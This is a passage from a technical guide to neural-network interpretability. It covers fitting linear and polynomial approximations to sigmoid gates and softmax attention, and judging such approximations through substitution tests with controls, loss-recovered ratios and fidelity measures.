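But a low R² does not have to mean a large error. When the sigmoid's input has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, the line's root-mean-square error is 0.018. The gate centred on zero has a larger error, 0.026, although its R² is 0.98. The nearly closed gate has a low R² because its output hardly varies, so even a small error is large relative to that variance.

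The signal the gate multiplies determines which of the two numbers matters. An error of 0.018 is negligible next to an output near 1, but this gate's average output is only 0.028. The line is negative for about one input in seven, and for those inputs a signal the gate should almost block passes through with its sign reversed. If the signal is large, this error may affect the rest of the network. A report of R² should therefore include the typical residual size and the average output.

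### Adding a cubic term

If a line doesn't fit well enough, the next thing to try is a polynomial of higher degree. For inputs centred on zero, a quadratic term does not help, because the sigmoid minus one half is an odd function (changing the sign of x changes only the sign of the result) and x² is even, so the first useful term to add is x³.

The fit is still ordinary least squares, with x and x³ as two separate inputs. For Gaussian inputs the coefficients again come from average derivatives. If b = E[σ‴(x)] is the average third derivative, repeated integration by parts gives

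σ(x) ≈ 0.5 + (a − s²b/2)x + (b/6)x³

and R² increases by s⁶b²/6 divided by the variance of the output. At a standard deviation of 1, b is −0.0624 and the fit is 0.5 + 0.238x − 0.0104x³. Its linear coefficient differs from the 0.207 of the best line because x and x³ are correlated. Its cubic coefficient is half the size of the Taylor coefficient, −1/48, for the same reason that the best slope is below 0.25.

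| Standard deviation of inputs | R² with a line | R² with a cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.930 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.878 | 0.962 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.846 |
| hard step | 0.637 | 0.743 |

At moderate spreads, a cubic removes most of the error left by the straight line. At a standard deviation of 2, the unexplained share of the variance falls from 7% to just over 1%. The cubic helps less when the function is saturated, and it still leaves a quarter of the variance of a hard step unexplained.

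The cubic is more accurate than a line within the range of the fit, but it can be badly wrong outside it. A line keeps rising, whereas the cubic for a standard deviation of 1 turns downwards at a pre-activation of about 2.8. At 5 it returns 0.39 where the sigmoid returns 0.99, so a gate that should be almost fully open appears less than half open. The cubic also makes the written-out formula longer.

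A quadratic term does help when the gate is nearly always closed, because the sigmoid is then close to an exponential, which curves in only one direction. In the exponential limit, with an input standard deviation of 1, adding x² raises R² from 0.58 to 0.87.

Several line segments can also approximate the sigmoid. This gives up the main benefit of a polynomial, which is having one formula for all inputs, and it takes many segments if small differences matter. Scott, Plan and Yılmaz (2026), in *Exact Signal Recovery from Generative Priors with Sigmoid Output Activation*, construct a piecewise-linear sigmoid that reproduces the difference between any two outputs to within a chosen percentage. For pre-activations between −4.6 and 4.6, their construction needs at most 68 segments to achieve 10% accuracy. A single line explains about 95% of the variance over nearly the same range, because a high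 R² is a much weaker requirement than reproducing every small difference accurately.

### Fits to whole layers

A gate or neuron is usually one of many in a layer, and a researcher may want a linear or polynomial formula for the whole layer. Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive such formulas for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinearity φ to each component of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂, adding a constant vector after each multiplication.

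If the input vector x is Gaussian, every pre-activation y is Gaussian too, and Stein's lemma gives the covariance between the output of neuron i and input component j:

Cov(φ(yᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ) × E[φ′(yᵢ)]

The best linear fit to the whole layer therefore replaces each neuron with its own best line. Demir and Björnson reach the same conclusion for radio receivers with several antennas, and add that it generally doesn't hold for other distributions. In those cases, the best linear prediction of one neuron's output may also depend on the pre-activations of other neurons in the layer.

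The neurons' residuals can be correlated, so the layer's R² is not an average of their R² values. Two neurons with nearly identical pre-activations have nearly identical residuals, and if W₂ adds their outputs, it adds their errors too. In Demir and Björnson's simulation of a four-antenna receiver, most of the distortions were correlated when the converters were coarse, some strongly, but the correlations almost disappeared with finer converters.

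Belrose and Rigg tested their formulas on a network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The network used ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, instead of a sigmoid. They measured the fits on synthetic images drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, with means and covariances matched to those of the ten digits.

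At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The share of variance that the linear fit left unexplained began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit's unexplained share stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use relations between pairs of pixels.

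The 95% figure does not carry over to sigmoids. For a single ReLU with Gaussian inputs centred on zero, a line explains 73% of the variance and a quadratic 97%, so a value above 95% is roughly what we would expect from the shape of ReLU, even without training. For a sigmoid with the same inputs, the quadratic term adds nothing.

The method is practical only for low degrees because higher ones take too much computation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and 307,720 products of two pixels, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg could not solve for the quadratic directly on the Gaussian mixture, so they computed it for standard normal inputs, where most of that matrix is zero, and then refined it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They consider degree two the highest that is feasible to compute analytically for networks with tens of thousands of components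 per layer.

They also checked whether the linear fit had found anything the original network uses. They used the fit's coefficients to compute the directions in image space on which it depends most, then removed those directions from the test images. Removing four directions pushed the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing ten brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the network relies on those directions, but weaker evidence that it uses them linearly, because a network that applied a hard threshold along the same ten directions would fail in the same way.

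## Fitting a line to a softmax over many tokens

Most attention heads choose among tens or thousands of tokens, so their weights do not depend on a single gap. Each of the n weights depends on all n scores, and the counterpart of the sigmoid's slope is a table of slopes, the Jacobian, which records how much each score moves each weight. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂pᵢ/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for j ≠ i

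where sᵢ is the attention score of token i and pᵢ is its weight. In matrix form this is diag(p) − ppᵀ, a matrix with the weights on its diagonal minus the table of all products of two weights. For the earlier example, with scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 and weights 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, raising the second score by 0.1 raises the second weight by about 0.021 and lowers the others by 0.014 and 0.007. If one weight is close to 1, every entry of the matrix is close to zero, and the softmax is saturated.

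### The expansion at equal scores

When all scores are equal, every weight is 1/n. The Jacobian's diagonal entries are then 1/n − 1/n² and the others are −1/n². Multiplying them by small changes in the scores and adding up gives the first-order expansion

pᵢ ≈ 1/n + (sᵢ − s̄)/n

where s̄ is the mean score. With two tokens this is 0.5 + (s₁ − s₂)/4, the tangent line of the sigmoid. The approximate weights always sum to one, but any token whose score is more than 1 below the mean receives a negative weight.

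Putting these weights into the head's output gives

output ≈ v̄ + (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)vᵢ

The first term is the average of the value vectors, and the second is the covariance between scores and values, both taken over the tokens the head can attend to. Each score is a dot product of the query and a key, so the second term is the query multiplied by a matrix computed from the keys and values. In some attention layers that learn regression from their context, a second head cancels the first term.

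Engineers use a similar formula, linear attention, to make transformers faster on long inputs. *On the Expressiveness of SoftMax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) shows that linear attention is the first-order approximation of the softmax's numerator. The paper also notes that linear attention is typically less accurate than softmax, which suggests that many trained networks benefit from the higher-order terms.

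### Why many tokens are harder than two

Suppose the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s (without an index, s is this spread, not a score). With many tokens, the softmax's denominator is close to n times the average exponential. Writing xᵢ for the centred score sᵢ − s̄, each weight as a multiple of the uniform weight is

n pᵢ ≈ e^(xᵢ − s²/2)

The weights are then log-normal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva, 2023) derives the same distribution for Gaussian queries and keys, provided the sequence is long and the variances are moderate.

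By Stein's lemma, the best line through these weights is 1 + xᵢ, exactly the expansion at equal scores. Refitting the slope therefore brings no improvement, although it rescues much of the fit for a sigmoid. R² is the same as for a gate that is nearly always closed:

R² = s² / (e^(s²) − 1)

The softmax and sigmoid cases match because one token's softmax weight is the sigmoid of x, where x is the token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other tokens' scores. With 1,000 tokens, x is typically about −7 or below.

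| Standard deviation of scores | R², many tokens | R², two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.886 |

The figures in the table are new calculations, not taken from a published source. In the two-token column, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of s√2.

With two tokens, the softmax is a sigmoid, which has no quadratic term, so for small s a line leaves only about s⁴/6 of the variance unexplained. With many tokens, a weight can't fall below zero but can rise to n times the uniform weight, so the curve bends upwards and, for small s, the line leaves about s²/2 of the variance unexplained. At s = 2, a token whose score is three standard deviations above the mean has about 55 times the uniform weight, but the line gives it 7 times. The line also gives 31% of the tokens a negative weight.

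Higher-degree polynomials help less here than for the sigmoid. The term of degree j adds s^(2j)/j! to the explained variance, so at s = 2 a cubic explains only 42% of the variance. A line works well for heads like the one at the colon in the satisfiability transformer. That head's scores span at most 0.16, so their standard deviation is at most 0.08, and the formula would give an R² of 0.997.

For a finite number of tokens, an exact version needs one more quantity, Q, the average over queries of the sum of squared weights. It is 1/n for uniform attention and 1 when a single token takes everything. For independent Gaussian scores, Stein's lemma gives

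best slope = (1 − Q)/(n − 1)

R² = n s²(1 − Q)² / ((n − 1)(nQ − 1))

With n = 2 this formula gives the sigmoid's R², and as the number of tokens grows it approaches the simpler formula. It converges slowly when the scores are widely spread. With 1,000 tokens and s = 2, numerical integration gives an R² of about 0.13, compared with 0.075 from the simpler formula, so the line still fits very poorly.

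### A linear output from nonlinear weights

Later layers receive the weighted average of the values, not the weights themselves. This average can be linear in the query even when the weights are far from linear in the scores. The clearest case is a long context of Gaussian tokens.

Let each token be a vector z drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Γ. The matrices K, Q and V turn tokens into keys, queries and values. (This Q is the query matrix, not the average above.) For a query token z₀, the score of token z is u·z, where u = KᵀQz₀ and K absorbs the division by √d. As the context grows, the sums in the softmax become averages over the distribution, and the output tends to

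E[Vz e^(u·z)] / E[e^(u·z)]

Suppose first that a token is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and multiplying by e^(uz) changes the exponent to

−z²/2 + uz = −(z − u)²/2 + u²/2

The last term doesn't depend on z, so dividing by the denominator removes it. What remains is the original bell curve, moved by u. Exponential weighting shifts a normal distribution without changing its shape. Completing the square works in the same way for vectors:

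−½(z − m)ᵀΓ⁻¹(z − m) + uᵀz = −½(z − m − Γu)ᵀΓ⁻¹(z − m − Γu) + constant

The weighted tokens are therefore Gaussian with mean m + Γu, and the output is

Vm + VΓKᵀQz₀

which is the average value plus a fixed matrix times the query token. Nothing in the derivation requires the scores to be small, so in this limit the result holds for any s.

The linear weights would also give exactly this output, even at s = 2, where the line explains less than a tenth of the variance of the weights. The errors cancel because, with Gaussian tokens, each value is a linear function of the score plus a part independent of the score. The residuals of the best line have mean zero and are uncorrelated with the score, so their product with the values, averaged over many tokens, tends to zero.

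The cancellation can fail with other distributions. If each token is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its value is the token itself, a long context gives an output of

(e^u − e^(−u)) / (e^u + e^(−u)) = tanh(u)

The linear weights would give u, so at u = 2 they output 2, while the softmax outputs 0.96. The linear formula can still work when tokens aren't exactly Gaussian. If a token has 64 independent components of +1 or −1 and the query spreads its sensitivity evenly over them, a score spread of 2 requires a sensitivity of only 0.25 per component. Each component of the softmax average is then tanh(0.25) = 0.245, almost the same as the linear 0.25. The formula is more likely to fail when the scores depend mainly on one or two features that fall into separate clusters.

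In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2026) use the Gaussian result from earlier work to extend theorems about linear attention to softmax. They point out that ordinary linear attention has the same limit as softmax only if the token mean m is zero, because its output tends to V(Γ + mmᵀ)u and the output of softmax tends to Vm + VΓu. A researcher fitting a real head should therefore centre the scores and include a constant term.

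The paper's main theorem applies when training on infinitely long prompts keeps the parameters within a bounded region and the tokens do not have heavy tails. Training on finite but long enough prompts then leads to a final loss at most slightly above that of the infinite case. The theorem doesn't specify how long the prompts must be.

Boursier and Boyer tested single-layer models on a regression task with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs. When they gave a softmax layer and a linear layer the same random weights, their outputs and gradients converged as prompts lengthened. The trained parameters were also closer together with longer prompts. Linear attention reached a lower loss than softmax at every prompt length, but the gap narrowed as prompts lengthened. When the input components were correlated, performance improved more slowly with prompt length and training was more erratic.

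This agreement doesn't depend on small scores. For five independent inputs of variance 1, the formula for the trained weights in the infinite-prompt limit implies scores with a standard deviation of about 1.5 for a typical query. A line would then explain only 27% of the variance of the softmax weights. But the inputs are Gaussian by design, so these experiments don't show whether heads in language models behave the same way.

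### How long the context has to be

The infinite-context formula assumes that the head averages over many tokens, but uneven weights reduce the number that effectively contribute. A standard measure of that number is the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ². It equals n for uniform weights and 1 when one token takes everything. For many Gaussian scores, the average of e^x is e^(s²/2) and the average of e^(2x) is e^(2s²), so

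effective number ≈ (n e^(s²/2))² / (n e^(2s²)) = n e^(−s²)

By this formula, 1,000 tokens act like 779 at s = 0.5, 368 at s = 1 and 18 at s = 2. At s = 2, the random error in the head's output is therefore roughly that of a plain average over 18 tokens.

The figure of 18 is somewhat too low for a context of this length. At s = 2, the average of e^(2x) depends mainly on tokens about four standard deviations above the mean, and a set of 1,000 draws seldom contains one. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) uses a similar averaging argument and gives the range in which it is safe. Applied to the sum of squared weights, its condition requires s to be below about √(ln n / 2), or 1.86 for 1,000 tokens. Placing 1,000 scores at evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution gives an effective number of about 48 at s = 2, which is still only about 5% of the context.

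At still larger spreads, the linear formula fails because it puts the weighted average score s standard deviations above the mean. At s = 4, that is higher than the largest score in most sets of 1,000 tokens, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest score. Alemanno puts the threshold at s = √(2 ln n), which is 3.7 for 1,000 tokens. Beyond it, a few tokens hold most of the weight however large n is. In his model, a layer attends over noisy copies of hidden patterns. At moderate spreads, its output is close to a majority vote of the copies of the right pattern, but well beyond the threshold it returns the single copy nearest to the query.

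Boursier and Boyer also bound the error at a finite length n. For one fixed query and a chosen probability of failure, the squared error is at most a constant divided by n. The constant contains a factor of e^(4s²), which is about 55 at s = 1 and 9 million at s = 2, so the bound is of little use for widely spread scores. It is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error may be smaller.

Averaging over queries makes convergence slower still, because some queries produce much larger scores than others. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, measure a head's sensitivity by its attention horizon H. For Gaussian tokens, this is the standard deviation of the scores when the query token lies one standard deviation from the mean in the direction that affects the scores most. They find that the error in the average output then shrinks as n^(−β), where

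β = 1 / (2(1 + H²))

Halving the error takes four times as many tokens when H is close to 0, 16 times as many when H = 1, and 1,024 times as many when H = 2. Simulations with four-dimensional Gaussian tokens matched this formula over a wide range of H, but Bohbot and colleagues have not proved that the rate is the best possible.

They also measured convergence on text from Wikipedia and news articles, using the language models BigBird and BERT. The error again fell more slowly than 1/√n, especially in layers with larger H. They then tested a BigBird model that sorted scientific papers into 11 categories with 86.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 84.5% when each query could attend only to a random sample of 1,101 keys, about a quarter of the total, and roughly doubling the sample added 0.7 percentage points. These results show how quickly attention on real text approaches its long-context limit, but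 not that the limit is linear, since real tokens are not Gaussian.

In large language models, the set of tokens that matter can be small. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, the smallest set of positions holding 95% of the attention grew from about 32 in a context of 2,000 tokens to about 140 in one of 32,000. If the distribution of scores had stayed the same, the set would have grown about 16-fold with the context, to around 500 positions. So the weights became more uneven as the context grew, and a long context alone doesn't guarantee a good average. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures predictions instead of weights. It reports that in contexts of 256 to 2,048 tokens, the number of attended tokens needed to keep the loss within 5% of the full model's also grew with length.

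Early layers are more promising for fitting a line. Nahshan and colleagues found that the scores in a small RoBERTa model, with one attention head per layer, spread out during training. Attention became almost completely focused in the middle layers but remained broad in the first layers.

### A constant denominator in GPT-2 Small

The first layer of GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models, allows a different simplification. It keeps the exponential and replaces the softmax's denominator with a constant. Six of the layer's twelve heads spread their attention over roughly the previous 50 tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones. For a given query, each score is approximately a term for the token's position plus a term for its content. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so

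pᵢ ≈ aᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

Here aᵢ is the weight that position i would receive if all the tokens were identical, and fᵢ is the exponential of the content term. The split is approximate because the model rescales the sum of the position and content vectors before computing the keys. A refined version of the split typically misplaces about 5% of the attention.

The denominator is a weighted average of the content factors. If the tokens were independent, its variance would be

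Var(Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ² × Var(f)

When attention is spread evenly over 50 positions, Σaⱼ² is 1/50. If the content terms are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the denominator's standard deviation is √((e^(s²) − 1)/50) times its mean. That is 8% of the mean at s = 0.5, 19% at s = 1 and 104% at s = 2. A head that spreads its attention widely and depends only weakly on content therefore has a stable denominator.

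If the denominator is a constant c, the output is

Σᵢ aᵢ (fᵢvᵢ / c)

The output is now a sum of one contribution per token. For a fixed query, each contribution depends only on the token and its position, not on the other tokens in the context. The formula is still nonlinear in the scores, but it removes the interaction between tokens that makes softmax hard to decompose. The six heads have similar positional patterns, so their contributions can be added into one vector per token. Their combined output is then close to a weighted bag of words, a summary of which tokens occurred recently that largely ignores their order.

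The constant can't be calculated from the model's weights alone because it depends on which tokens are common in the text. One calibration text supplies the denominators, with the query fixed as the word "the", and the rest of the formula uses only the weights. The formula predicts which of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP layer should respond to the general character of a passage. About 100 of them can receive a contribution above a threshold of 5 from at least one token in the vocabulary, and most of these neurons have a recognisable theme. For example, neuron 704 receives large positive contributions from "UK", "favour" and "centre" and large negative ones from "color", "center" and "program", and it is active on text in British or Commonwealth English.

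The harder test is to predict a neuron's activation on particular passages. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious text, the predictions follow the overall rise and fall of the activation and are mostly correct about whether the neuron is active. At individual tokens they are off by about 0.5. Whether these errors matter depends on later layers, which might average them away or use the exact values. The test covers individual neurons and does not measure the effect on the model's next-token predictions.

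Some of the six heads have less stable denominators than others. Head 6 favours keywords and head 8 favours common function words, so their denominators change with the density of keywords in the text. Neighbouring words in real text are related, which makes the denominator vary more than the calculation for independent tokens suggests. During roughly the first 50 tokens, the start-of-text marker's large content factor distorts the average. The approximation is unsuitable for three other heads in the layer, which attend mainly to the previous five tokens and have unstable denominators. Fixing the query as "the" is probably the largest source of error, because the contributions of the other tokens change somewhat with the query.

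Mongaras and Larson found that a simple vector norm can effectively replace the denominator in softmax attention in general. The norm still varies with the context, so this result is weaker than showing that the denominator can be treated as constant, but it also suggests that the denominator mainly sets the scale of the output.

### Choosing between weights and outputs

A researcher has to fit the weights to explain which tokens a head selects and how their scores lead to that selection. Fitting the weights is also the right choice for predicting what happens when one token changes. At s = 2, the linear weights can give the correct output for a long Gaussian context and still underestimate a high-scoring token's contribution eightfold. Replacing that token's value would reveal the error.

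Fitting the output makes more sense when the question is what the head passes on to later layers, because many changes to the weights don't affect the output. With 128 tokens and values of 64 components, the weights can change in at least 63 independent ways without altering their sum or the head's output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and calls the remainder effective attention. In the language model BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for sequences shorter than 64 tokens and become less similar as sequences get longer. Raw attention has a sharp peak on the separator token that disappears in effective attention. A line fitted to the raw weights would partly be fitting that peak, even though it doesn't affect the output.

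An error in an attention weight changes the output more when the token's value vector is longer. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. For the same reason, a useful intermediate check is to multiply each weight's residual by the token's value vector, add the results, and measure the length of the sum.

A researcher can fit the output in two ways. The first is to compute the average value and the score–value covariance separately for each context, which tests the linear weights through their effect on the output. The second is to regress the output on the query across many contexts, which tests whether one fixed matrix is enough. The second test is stricter because it also requires the covariance of keys and values to stay nearly the same across contexts. If the tokens are roughly Gaussian, the fitted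 matrix should match VΓKᵀQ, which can be computed from the weights and the token covariance without fitting. A large mismatch would mean that the regression works for some other reason and may fail on contexts with a different mix of tokens.

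## Running a substitution test and judging its result

A high R² doesn't guarantee that the network will behave the same with the line in place, so the researcher has to put the line into the network and run it.

### The procedure

The researcher first splits the data, then fits the line on one part and evaluates it on the other. A line for a single gate has only two coefficients and will rarely overfit, but a linear fit to a whole layer can have a million coefficients and may overfit. The researcher should also choose which behaviour to measure before running the test, because with enough measures, one will usually look good.

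The test replaces σ(x) with α + βx at each pre-activation x and leaves every learned weight unchanged. Outputs below 0 or above 1 have to stay as they are, because clipping them would bend the line at each end and bring back saturation. Running the substitution code once with σ(x) in place of the line is a useful check, because it should reproduce the original network's outputs exactly.

The first tests replace one gate or head at a time, and later ones replace all of them together. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) follows the same procedure with the MLP layers of several language models, which contain a different nonlinearity. Balogh fitted a linear map to each layer on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on other passages. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a single layer other than the first raised perplexity by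 1.6% to 12.3%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase from replacing one layer was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%.

Replacing twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%. Replacing any one of them alone had raised it by at most 2.5%, and twelve increases of 2.5% compound to only 34%. One likely reason is that the later replacements were fitted on undistorted inputs but received inputs distorted by the earlier ones. The researcher could refit each replacement with the earlier ones in place, but the later fits would then partly correct earlier errors and would no longer approximate the original functions.

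A single bad replacement can also look harmless because another part of the network compensates for the error. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of two components that do the same computation. A bad replacement for either one may change nothing while the other still works, so the test has to replace both at once.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious form of this self-repair in GPT-2 Small. One head lowers the probability of words that earlier parts of the network have copied from the context. If a researcher disables the copying heads, this head has less to suppress, which offsets some of the damage. In one task, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

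### Controls and the share of loss recovered

The rise in loss means little until we know how much the network had to lose. The usual summary therefore compares the line with the constant baseline, which replaces the function with its average output:

share recovered = (L_constant − L_line) / (L_constant − L_original)

Here L is the loss on the evaluation data. Suppose L is 2.00 for the original network, 2.50 for the constant baseline and 2.05 for the line. The line then recovers (2.50 − 2.05)/(2.50 − 2.00), or 90%, of the gap between the constant baseline and the original network. The table adds invented results for the other controls.

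| Replacement | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 2.00 | 100% |
| Cubic | 2.01 | 98% |
| Best line | 2.05 | 90% |
| Line with half the best slope | 2.20 | 60% |
| Tangent line | 2.30 | 40% |
| Hard step | 2.40 | 20% |
| Constant | 2.50 | 0% |

The constant baseline checks whether the network uses the function's variation at all. Some attention heads may barely use it. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced the attention weights of selected heads with their averages midway through pretraining. Perplexity rose by only 0.77% with a quarter of the heads changed this way and by 2.49% with half. The models had the rest of pretraining to adapt, so the same change to a finished model would probably raise perplexity more. Still, if substituting a line in heads like these raised perplexity by 1%, that would be poor evidence of linearity, because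 a constant might do about as well.

The line with half the slope tests whether the network needs the full slope. Both lines should give the average output at the average input, so that only their slopes differ. If the half-slope line had also recovered 90%, the result would show only that the output has to rise with the input. This line can easily do as well as the original when a later step rescales the signal.

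Substituting the tangent line tests the narrower claim that a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network. In the table, the tangent line fails but the best line works, which suggests that the inputs spread too widely for the tangent line to stay accurate.

Here the cubic recovers most of the performance that the line lost, so the line probably fails to capture mild curvature. If the cubic had done no better than the line, a more likely explanation would be that the network depends on strong saturation or on a few extreme inputs.

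Replacing a sigmoid with a hard step, or a softmax with argmax, tests the opposite hypothesis, that the network uses the function as a switch. Argmax gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. A sigmoid gate whose inputs form two tight clusters at −6 and 6 would probably pass the test with a line, but it would also pass with a step, so the line's success would give no evidence about the curve between the clusters.

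One of the networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* is a two-layer transformer that predicts closing brackets. Its second layer attends almost entirely to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Replacing the softmax in that layer with argmax gave a faithful copy of the network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training. A straight line would have to match that result before anyone could call this head linear.

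The share recovered depends on the baseline. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which evaluates sparse autoencoders (tools that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features), uses activations of zero as its baseline instead of their average. If zeroing the output in the example above raised the loss to 4.50, the same line would recover 98% instead of 90%. Setting a gate's output to zero keeps it always shut, which can do far more damage than holding it at its average. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, scores based on the two baselines are not comparable.

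The ratio also becomes unstable when the constant does almost as well as the original network. If their losses are 2.01 and 2.00, a sampling error of 0.005 moves the ratio by 50 percentage points. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) ran into this problem with a similar ratio, which can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%. For its main results, the paper instead reports how often the altered model still ranks a correct match above an incorrect one. Printing the three losses next to the percentage is a simpler precaution.

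### Why R² and behaviour can disagree

A line with a high R² can still destroy the behaviour if later layers use its residual. Take the earlier fit to the pre-activations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with an R² of 0.993. Suppose a later layer also receives x by another route and computes

30 × (σ(x) − 0.5 − 0.1985x)

This layer's result is about 0.5, −1, 0, 1 and −0.5 for the five inputs with the sigmoid in place, but zero for all of them with the line. The line missed only 0.7% of the variance, but the layer's result depended entirely on that part.

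Small errors can also compound across layers. If twelve successive layers each make a signal 3% too large, it ends up 43% too large. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the total error would typically be about 10%. Errors from a fitted line are often systematic, because the line is too high or too low over whole ranges of the input.

Values outside the sigmoid's limits are especially damaging in a recurrent network. If a forget gate received a pre-activation of 4 for ten steps, the sigmoid would keep 83% of the memory. The same line returns 1.29 at that input, so it would multiply the memory by 13 over the ten steps. Even if such inputs are too rare to lower R² noticeably, a single run of them could ruin the rest of the sequence.

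A poor fit can also leave the behaviour intact. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 10, the best line explains only 73% of the sigmoid's variance. But if the next step only checks whether the output is above 0.5, the line always gives the right answer, because both functions cross 0.5 at the same input. A hard step would do equally well, so the step control is needed to avoid a wrong conclusion. In the attention head with a long Gaussian context, by contrast, the line works because its errors cancel in the weighted average of the values.

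### Fidelity and performance

The share of loss recovered measures how well the altered network does its task. Fidelity measures how closely it matches the original network, including where the original is wrong. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs, so equal accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity.

Fidelity needs its own measure. For a classifier, the simplest is the share of inputs on which both networks predict the same class. For a language model, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities, which is zero only when those probabilities are identical.

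How well a substitute appears to work can depend heavily on the measure. McDougall and colleagues replaced the suppressing head's output with a version that kept only their proposed mechanism. They compared this with a baseline that replaced the head's direct effect on the model's output with its average. The substitute preserved 76.9% of the head's effect as measured by KL divergence and 82% by average loss, but only 45% by the average absolute change in loss.

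The last two figures differ because gains and losses on individual tokens cancel in the average. If a replacement raises the loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, the average loss stays the same even though every prediction has changed. Cancellation matters for this head because the head harms almost as many predictions as it helps.

McDougall and colleagues also tried this kind of substitution on other heads in the last three layers, and for many of them it preserved more than half of the effect. The suppressing head still had the highest score, 76.9%, but that is less impressive when heads with other roles often score so well. A researcher who fits lines should likewise try them on units that are clearly not linear.

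A replacement sometimes outperforms the original network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, the original was about 75% accurate on the deeply nested brackets, and the argmax version did slightly better. The argmax version is therefore a wrong description of the original, because it overstates how well the network handles deeper nesting. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a sparse autoencoder that lowers the language model's loss. The KL divergence from the original model is more than four times that of a standard alternative, which the paper attributes to sharper predictions of the correct token.

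If replacing the curve with a line improves performance by more than sampling error, the curvature was not helping on this data. This finding about performance doesn't show that the original network computes linearly, and the linear account mispredicts the original's behaviour on every input where the two networks differ. The same caution applies to the transformer that adds modulo 113, whose loss improved under some of Nanda and colleagues' simplifications.

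*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines the opposite case, a faithful replacement that performs badly. Eshbaugh treats a whole network f as a black box and finds the linear function g of the inputs that best fits f's outputs. The linearity score is the R² of that fit. It is calculated without the true answers, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of either f or g.

Eshbaugh first checked the score on x·sin(x) with added noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fit the data well, with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01. We would expect a score near zero because the function has the same value at x and −x, so the best line through it is flat.

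He then trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and compared three models.

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92, but it predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary linear regression. The small part of the network's output that the surrogate missed greatly affected accuracy.

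Some of the gap may come from how the surrogate was fitted or how the data were split. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same data, the figures would imply that adding a linear correction to the network could raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems too good for real insurance data.

A third experiment tested predictions of California house prices, with training data only from the middle 80% of incomes. In this range, the linearity score was about 0.65 and the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. For the top 10% of incomes, the network was much less accurate, and the surrogate's error was 0.086 smaller than the network's. The score was almost the same as before, so it did not indicate that the surrogate had become the more accurate model.

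### Equivalence and replaceability

A substitution test checks only the network's final output. Palumbo and colleagues propose a stricter standard that also covers the values inside the network. They divide the network into a sequence of components and pair each one with a step of the proposed interpretation. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the interpretation's terms, and another translates them back. Four axioms specify what must agree.

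| | One step, given the network's real activations | All steps from the input up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values agree | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Final output stays the same | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Replacing one sigmoid with a line while everything before it runs normally tests component replaceability. In a test of prefix replaceability, the written-out linear formula computes everything from the input up to that point, and the original network computes the rest.

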